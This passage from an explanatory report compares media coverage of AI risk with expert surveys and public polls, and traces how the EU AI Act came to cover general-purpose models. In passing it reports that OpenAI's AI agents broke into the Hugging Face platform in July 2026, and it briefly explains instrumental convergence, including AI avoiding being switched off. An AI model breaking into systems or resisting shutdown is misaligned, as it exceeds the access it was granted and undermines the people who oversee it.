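This calculation is rough because the researchers tested the model on summaries, not whole articles. Still, errors of this size could not move existential risk anywhere near the top.

The choice of articles is a more serious limitation. Paywalls and dead links prevented the researchers from retrieving about three quarters of the articles they wanted, so the sample leans towards free news sites. It includes no articles from Latin America. European outlets covered existential risk more than most, at 9.0%, but the sample contains only articles in English, so it is a poor guide to what French or German voters were reading while the European Union negotiated its AI Act. The count also stops in October 2024, almost two years before existential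 risk became major news in September 2026.

### A second count, with different categories

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the same months in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the researchers used the seven broad domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that described a harm or risk and was much better at sorting them, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had labelled by hand.

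Socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage in the United States and South Africa. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, more articles mentioned malicious use of AI, which includes fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, than mentioned those harms, though in some of these countries the difference was slight. AI system safety, which includes existential risk, was not among the two most covered domains in any country.

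That domain includes both AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and software that makes mistakes or that nobody can explain. In the American articles on this domain, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. The 27-country study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

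Coverage of discrimination was even more divided. It appeared in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. But many of the right-leaning articles were complaints about bias against conservatives, or about an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A legislator who saw only the totals would miss this difference.

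### What AI risk specialists ranked highest

The most detailed expert ranking comes from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

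The survey used 24 narrower risks from the MIT repository. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. At the lowest level, nobody suffers more than minor injuries. The highest, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or a comparable disaster, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

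The researchers combined the points into an average severity. An expert who gave 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points to the five levels, from lowest to highest, would produce a score of

(5 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.45

The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column comes from a separate question in which all the experts chose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24.

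| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23.5% |
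| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Outside the top five |

The order within this table means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The average also counts the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "negligible" to "minor", which anyone who thinks extinction is in a class of its own can reasonably object to. The top level has no upper limit, so an expert who expected a million deaths would give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The survey therefore cannot show where its experts rank existential risk. The closest item is probably misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. It was not in the top five for severity, although the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17%.

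The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that these figures can't be added together because one disaster could belong to several categories. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that risks this large would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

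Nuclear power has already caused a catastrophe by the survey's financial standard, so the comparison with it is less damning than it sounds. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about ¥21.5 trillion, close to $200 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the standard at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

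The percentages may also be too high. Experts estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and people often specialise in what worries them. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The other 40% or so of the panel came through a public form or professional networks, and Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

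The experts also disagreed with one another, particularly about how likely the worst outcomes are. If they had picked their three concerns at random, each risk would have received votes from 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, received votes from little more than twice that share. A headline could truthfully call these the experts' leading concern, even though nearly three quarters of the experts left them out of their top three.

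### How the question changes the answer

Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as requiring about 800 million deaths, instead of one million, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. The highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Much of that difference probably comes from the definition, but some comes from who made the forecasts. In one such tournament, held in 2022, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. Their record covers events within a few years, so they may not be better judges of the next 75 years.

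The best-known survey of people who build AI is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The answers are now mainly a historical record because AI has advanced so quickly since then, but the survey remains the clearest demonstration of how the wording of a question can change the answers.

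One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second estimate should be lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Describing a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine, much as a vivid news story might.

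The same survey could be used to argue either that a newspaper had neglected extinction or that it had the order of harms about right. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But when respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. These results are compatible, since a person can think that extinction is unlikely but possible and that deepfakes are certain.

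Open questions tend to produce much lower figures for any one danger than lists of scenarios do, as the Eurobarometer's did for GM food, because respondents have to think of the dangers themselves. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. Such a question is useful for finding out what comes to mind first, but someone who answers "disinformation" may also take existential risk seriously, so the answers don't show how many researchers dismiss it.

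The choice of experts affects the results, as it did with nuclear power, where life scientists saw more danger than physicists did. A panel of AI risk researchers is made up of people who already thought the subject deserved a career. People who publish at AI conferences are a broader group, but many have never worked on safety. Pew Research Center also drew its AI experts from conferences and found them far more hopeful than the public.

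Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. If AI is a tool, the main dangers are careless and malicious users, and a law can deal with them by regulating how AI is used. But if it is an agent, a model could be dangerous even when careful people use it, so a law would have to regulate how companies build it.

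Field also found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts could easily agree with this because they didn't have to say how large the risks are or what should receive less attention instead. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

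Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That may help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and some experts may have skipped the literature because they found its starting assumptions implausible. European officials similarly assumed that ignorance explained opposition to GM food, but better-informed people were no more favourable to it.

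### The two orderings side by side

A share of articles depends on what else is in the news, so comparing the 7% of articles that mention existential risk with the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities does not show whether the news gives existential risk too little attention. If the outlets in the 27-country study had published another 10,000 articles about AI and jobs, the same 1,180 articles on existential risk would have made up 4.5% of the total, although neither the danger nor the amount written about it would have changed.

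News also mostly reports events. Reporters can write a new story about every fraud with a cloned voice, but they can cover only warnings and arguments about a catastrophe that has never happened. There is also no accepted way to convert a probability into a fair share of coverage. An editor who believed in a 20% chance of disaster would still have to decide how often there was something new to report.

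Comparing the orderings is more reasonable if both sides use the same categories. The six-country news study and the Delphi survey use nearly the same ones, since the 24 risks fit inside the seven MIT domains. The next table pools the articles from all six countries and shows which domains the experts' leading risks fall under.

| MIT domain | Share of articles | Among the experts' five most severe risks | Among the experts' five most common concerns |
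|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.1% | Competitive dynamics; concentration of power | Concentration of power |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% | Weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation and influence |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% | None | None |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% | Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities |
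| Misinformation | 19.0% | False information | Loss of a shared reality |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% | None | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% | None | None |

The news and expert rankings agree more than the complaint about the news suggests. The two domains that got the most coverage also contain three of the experts' five most severe risks and three of their five most common concerns. Some differences in the news ranking are also too small to matter, such as the seven articles that separate AI system safety from misinformation. Almost two thirds of the articles were American, and if each country counted equally, malicious use would narrowly overtake socioeconomic harms.

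News coverage and the experts' rankings differ most clearly on discrimination. It received slightly more coverage than AI system safety but did not appear in either of the experts' top fives. It accounted for at least 15% of the articles in every country, so coding errors are unlikely to explain its high share of coverage. But the survey's definition of severity makes it hard for discrimination to score highly. A biased algorithm can treat many people unfairly without causing anywhere near a million deaths, and oppression must be worldwide to get the highest score.

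This reverses the old disagreement over nuclear power, in which the public was the side that considered disastrous years. With AI, the experts estimated the chance of a disaster, while the news mostly reported harms that occur in ordinary years. Neither ordering is simply wrong, but a legislature that followed only one of them would miss either the ordinary harms or the risk of a disaster.

The news and the experts agree less about socioeconomic harms than they appear to. The 27-country study found economic risks, including lost jobs, in about a quarter of its articles, whereas the experts ranked an AI race and the concentration of power highest in this domain. They still took jobs seriously, giving inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. The domain also includes environmental harm, the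 topic that the 27-country study found in the fewest articles. The experts gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with such efforts, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks, though only the 34 or so specialists in the subject rated it.

The table understates the gap for existential risk. The 19.1% for AI system safety includes articles about software that makes mistakes, and only 7.24% of articles in the 27-country study mentioned an existential risk. The experts considered dangerous capabilities at least as severe as any other risk. This contrast is the best evidence for the complaint that news coverage neglected what worried the specialists, but it is indirect, because dangerous capabilities include helping a person build a weapon, which need not threaten humanity's survival.

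Timing could explain some of these gaps. The last articles date from October 2024, and the survey began 11 months later, when AI systems were considerably more capable. Experts surveyed in 2023 might have ranked dangerous capabilities lower, and newspapers may have covered them more in 2025.

Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the expert documents behind the MIT repository, counting mentions in both to avoid comparing shares with probabilities. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the documents, 71% of which mentioned it. Misinformation ranked fifth in the news and last in the documents, at 46%. By this measure, journalists seem to pay more attention to misinformation than experts do. Yet the Delphi panel put false information among the five most severe risks. How often experts write about a risk is evidently a poor guide to how severe they think it is, and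 the same may be true of journalists.

Human-computer interaction, which includes people relying too much on AI or becoming emotionally dependent on it, got the least coverage of the seven domains. Overreliance came twentieth of the 24 risks when Saeri and colleagues ordered them by severity, which suggests that the light coverage was justified. But it came eighth when the same experts named their top concerns, and by that ranking the news seems to have neglected it.

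## What the public fears from AI

Americans are much less optimistic about AI than the people who work on it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This 39-point gap falls between the gaps Pew found in 2015 on nuclear plants (20 points) and GM food (51 points).

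The resemblance to the nuclear and GMO controversies is much weaker for particular harms, and for extinction it depends on the poll question. Polls about AI and extinction have produced figures from 7% to 73%, mostly because they measured different things.

### Pew's experts and the public

Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Of these experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Some of the difference in optimism may come from these different prospects. A researcher whose salary has risen with the AI industry and a cashier who expects to be replaced by a machine could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it is good news.

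The public was much more worried about jobs than the experts were. Among the public, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts, and 56% were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. The public was also more worried that AI would weaken connections between people (57% to 37%). But experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs, almost twice the share of the public.

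On several other harms the groups hardly differed. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and the experts were slightly more worried than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% to 66%). About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. The experts evidently shared many of the public's fears but expected the benefits to outweigh them. Such agreement was less common in the older controversies, where many experts thought the public's main fears were mistaken.

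Men and women also differed over AI, as they had over nuclear power. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert average would have been about 50% instead of 56%, so the predominance of men in the sample explains only a little of the gap between the experts and the public.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap in a mostly European survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so these percentages are a poor guide to opinion in any country. Still, not everyone who builds AI is an optimist, since about half of the practitioners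 expected its long-term effect to be negative.

### Three ways to count people who fear extinction

A pollster can count the people who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction, those who agree that it might be one, or those who rank that danger above their other worries. Poll reports often treat these as the same.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without prompting, the three things they considered most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, after weighting to match the population. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. In a similar exercise by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, about 7% of Americans and 11% of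 Dutch people mentioned AI.

The British figure roughly doubles when people are given a list of possible causes, with about 17% picking AI in a 2023 poll by the polling company YouGov. In that poll, respondents seem to have chosen only about two causes each, compared with three in the open survey, so AI's share should have fallen, as climate change's did. Elsey and Moss suggest that extinction by AI may seem plausible to people who would not have thought of it themselves. Others may have thought of it but felt silly writing it down.

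Americans gave much the same answer when YouGov (2025) had them choose up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and AI came fifth with 16%. But the three-choice limit can distort comparisons between groups. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% to 12%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

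Far more people agree that AI could cause extinction than pick it as a leading cause. In another survey, YouGov had Americans judge nine possible causes separately, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But AI ranked seventh of the nine, and nuclear weapons got 70%. A newspaper could report from this result that almost half of Americans expect AI to end humanity, or that Americans consider AI one of the less likely causes. A quarter of respondents also thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, which suggests that people use the word "likely" loosely in such surveys.

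Elsey and Moss cite an earlier American survey in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. By this measure, the public fears extinction more than AI researchers do, just as it feared reactors more than most experts did. But the wide spread of answers suggests that many people had no settled estimate, and probably few had much practice estimating such probabilities.

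The fear of extinction looks much weaker when compared with other concerns. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, so only about 2% held both views. The other 4% or so who ranked AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely and were presumably concerned about jobs, children or electricity bills.

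These voters may still care. Someone can believe that nuclear war may well end civilisation and still vote on the price of food, because they have no idea what a vote could do about the war. For a politician, though, the result is much the same as if voters didn't care, since hardly any votes depend on the issue.

Ignorance does not explain the lack of priority very well. In the survey of nine causes, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may differ from other people in age and education, so using AI tools may not have caused the worry. But if fear of AI came mainly from unfamiliarity, the people who never used the tools should have been more concerned.

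### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of this kind, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors feared that existential risk would take attention away from present harms. The opposite complaint is that present harms crowd existential risk out of the news. Both assume that people have a limited capacity to worry about AI.

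*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

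Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated immediate harms higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, even when they had just read five stories about the end of humanity.

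The evidence against distraction is good but not perfect. In the first experiment, the existential stories slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, but in the second they lowered ratings of how significant those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 were false, about 3.5 would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the 5% limit.

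The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. The same rating rose by 0.11 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 points. A fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. The third experiment deserves more weight than the second because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. If existential stories do distract individual readers, the effect is probably small.

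Participants thought existential risks, if they came about, would be roughly as significant as immediate risks or benefits. Taken literally, these ratings put human extinction on a level with biased decisions and lost jobs. Perhaps people gave high scores to anything that sounded serious, or found the existential scenario too remote to treat as a real event. Either way, the scale seems to have been a poor measure of how bad people thought extinction would be.

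The experiments also tested individual readers' responses within a single survey, whereas many critics were worried about institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a front page has room for only one lead story and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes describes the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

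There are also reasons to doubt the institutional version. Critics sometimes argue that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the success of ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. In November 2023, five months after the *Nature* editorial, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and on its use in the public interest, so the publicity about extinction had evidently not stopped funding for such work.

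After reading five alarming stories, people thought AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they still worried most about immediate harms. This unchanged order of worries is the most important result for the news explanation. Months of such stories might have more effect, or readers might get used to them and respond less.

### The news of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon was a junior employee four months into the job, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The head of Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, replied publicly that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Posts about the warning got 142 million views on X within about 36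 hours, and members of Congress from both parties called for new safeguards.

Axios notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and many others had given similar warnings for years. The theory of social amplification helps to explain why this one spread. Coxon's resignation suggested that people inside a leading laboratory were frightened of their own work, though it added no measurement of the danger. Washington was already nervous because in July OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei then published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, which kept the story in the news.

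*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and 17% of all respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

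The table shows why it would be a mistake to compare these figures with earlier ones and conclude that opinion had been transformed.

| What people said | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named AI, without a list, among three likely causes of extinction | British adults, summer 2024 | 9% |
| Picked AI from a list, with up to three choices | American adults, August 2025 | 16% |
| Thought extinction because of AI likely | American voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
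| Were concerned that AI would end the human race | American adults, April 2023 | 46% |
| Saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | American adults, September 2026 | About two thirds |
| Were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | American adults, September 2026 | 73% |

The questions generally become easier to agree with further down the table. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully tell one pollster that it is unlikely and another that the chance is moderate. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because something can "potentially threaten" human survival without being expected to end it.

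The polls also found that people could distrust AI companies without dismissing their warnings. Quinnipiac reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Months earlier, CBS News (2026) had found that 78% thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to gain power. Yet only 26% in the Politico poll dismissed the leaders' warnings about extinction as a marketing stunt. In the nuclear controversy, distrust made people discount official reassurance. Distrust seems to make people discount warnings less, perhaps because they do not expect a company to speak badly of its own product.

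### Did the news change opinion?

To tell whether opinion moved with the news, we need a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after it. The clearest case is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, it was 53%, so the whole increase came before Coxon resigned. However, the question is about daily life, so someone who had become terrified of extinction might still have given the same answer as in March.

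Other polls show that people were uneasy well before September. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 46% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% positive. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The September stories reached a public that already disliked the technology, mainly for reasons largely unrelated to extinction. Axios says the earlier backlash centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

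The record for extinction itself is patchier. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in early April that AI would cause the end of the human race. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI the following month, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction at the end of May. When YouGov repeated the question in November, the figure was 43%. Concern had apparently stayed level or fallen slightly despite a great deal of publicity. The April poll is an imperfect baseline, because it came less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development.

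Concern then seems to have faded. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey in which 36% gave a similar answer. This fits Gallup (2026), which found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

By September 2026 concern had risen again among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The comparison spans three years, so it cannot isolate the effect of the September news, but it is evidence against the idea that everyone who follows the news simply adopts its priorities. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones until at least late 2024, yet liberals became more worried.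 Partisan feelings about the technology industry and its ties to President Trump's administration may explain this better than the number of articles does.

The September coverage may well have raised concern about extinction, especially among people who had barely considered it. YouGov headlined its poll with *The Economist*, from 18 to 21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But almost half of Americans were already concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. The coverage did much more to make extinction a political subject, and the best way to measure that effect would be to ask voters again for their two most important issues.

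Even then, fear of extinction had not displaced more ordinary fears. In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 52% of Americans surveyed were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

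## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a good test of whether the news determined the law's priorities, because most of its drafts are public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it became law in 2024. The proposal contained nothing about existential risk, but the final law requires companies with the most capable models to guard against losing control of them. An explanation based on the news has to account for both the original omission and the later requirement.

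### A product-safety law for AI

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the system of checks as adapted from product safety law. Under those rules, a manufacturer tests its product against legal requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, then attaches a CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the EU. This approach was less cautious than European GM law, which bans the sale of a GM crop until the authorities approve it.

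A company's duties depended on what its AI system was for. The proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk uses included sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and keeping a regulated product safe. Companies had to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and almost all other uses carried no new duties.

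Under the proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to check its training data for bias, keep records, make sure a person could overrule the software, and usually certify its own compliance. None of these requirements would apply to a company that used the same underlying model to write dialogue for a video game. This distinction makes sense for discrimination, which depends on how people use a system, but the proposal had no category for models that could be dangerous whatever their buyers wanted them for.

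### Why the proposal left out existential risk

Existing law explains much of the omission. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on its power over the internal market. The proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), gives the law's purposes as improving that market and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. EU law already dealt with unsafe products, discrimination and automated decisions based on personal data, but not with human extinction. Officials who extended those laws to AI would probably have produced much the same list of uses regardless of press coverage.

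The Commission's advisers had also considered long-term dangers and given them little weight. Its 52-member expert group, drawn from universities, companies and campaign organisations, published ethics guidelines in April 2019, mostly about matters such as human oversight, privacy and fairness. The group mentioned longer-term concerns briefly and noted in a footnote that many people thought superintelligence unrealistic. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later wrote that he had helped to draft a list of "red lines", which included AI that people can no longer understand or control. He said industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The Commission's 2020 White Paper, which eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* names as the forerunner of the proposal, concentrated on high-risk uses.

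News may still have influenced what went on the list. In January 2020 the *New York Times* exposed Clearview AI, a company that had built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Parliament later added a ban on that practice. The article counts by Allaham and colleagues begin in January 2022, too late to show what newspapers stressed while the Commission was drafting. But even if reporters helped to get facial recognition onto the list, more stories about extinction would not necessarily have had the same effect, because the Commission could build on existing privacy law for facial recognition and had nothing comparable for extinction.

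### How general-purpose AI entered the text

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each adopt a version of a Commission proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Council added general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, to the AI Act.

| Date | Event | Duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
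| November 2021 | First Council draft to mention it | None merely for being general-purpose |
| 18 November 2022 | Governments' ambassadors settle the Council's version | Some high-risk duties if a system could have a high-risk use |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No change |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in AI development | No change |
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's committees approve their version | All providers of "foundation models" must assess and reduce risks |
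| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and executives sign the statement on extinction | No change |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy circulate a joint paper | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree | Basic duties for most models, heavier ones for models with systemic risk |

The Council adopted its version unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), but the ambassadors had settled the wording 12 days before ChatGPT came out. Publicity about ChatGPT therefore came too late to explain why general-purpose AI was first included in the law, and lobbying is a better explanation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, had asked for rules on general-purpose AI in 2021. OpenAI lobbied in the other direction, telling EU officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not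 in itself high-risk.

Publicity mattered much more in 2023. The institute organised the letter calling for a pause, and less than four weeks later 12 members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with their own. They found parts of the first letter unnecessarily alarmist but agreed with its core message, and they promised rules designed for very powerful AI. The committees' text, which followed in May, covered risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but did not mention extinction. The statement on extinction was published 19 days later, so it could not have affected the text.

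On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, quoted the extinction warning in her annual speech to Parliament. According to ANSA (2023), she called for a global panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel. Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that she also asked for the Act's adoption "as soon as possible".

The strongest pressure that autumn was to weaken the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the AI company Mistral, helped initiate the letter. In October, French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry, after which Germany's economy minister,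 Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules. The three governments then proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is partisan, but the governments' joint paper confirms that they wanted weaker rules.

They got part of what they wanted. Binding duties survived, but the heaviest ones now applied only to models that pose a "systemic risk".

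### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

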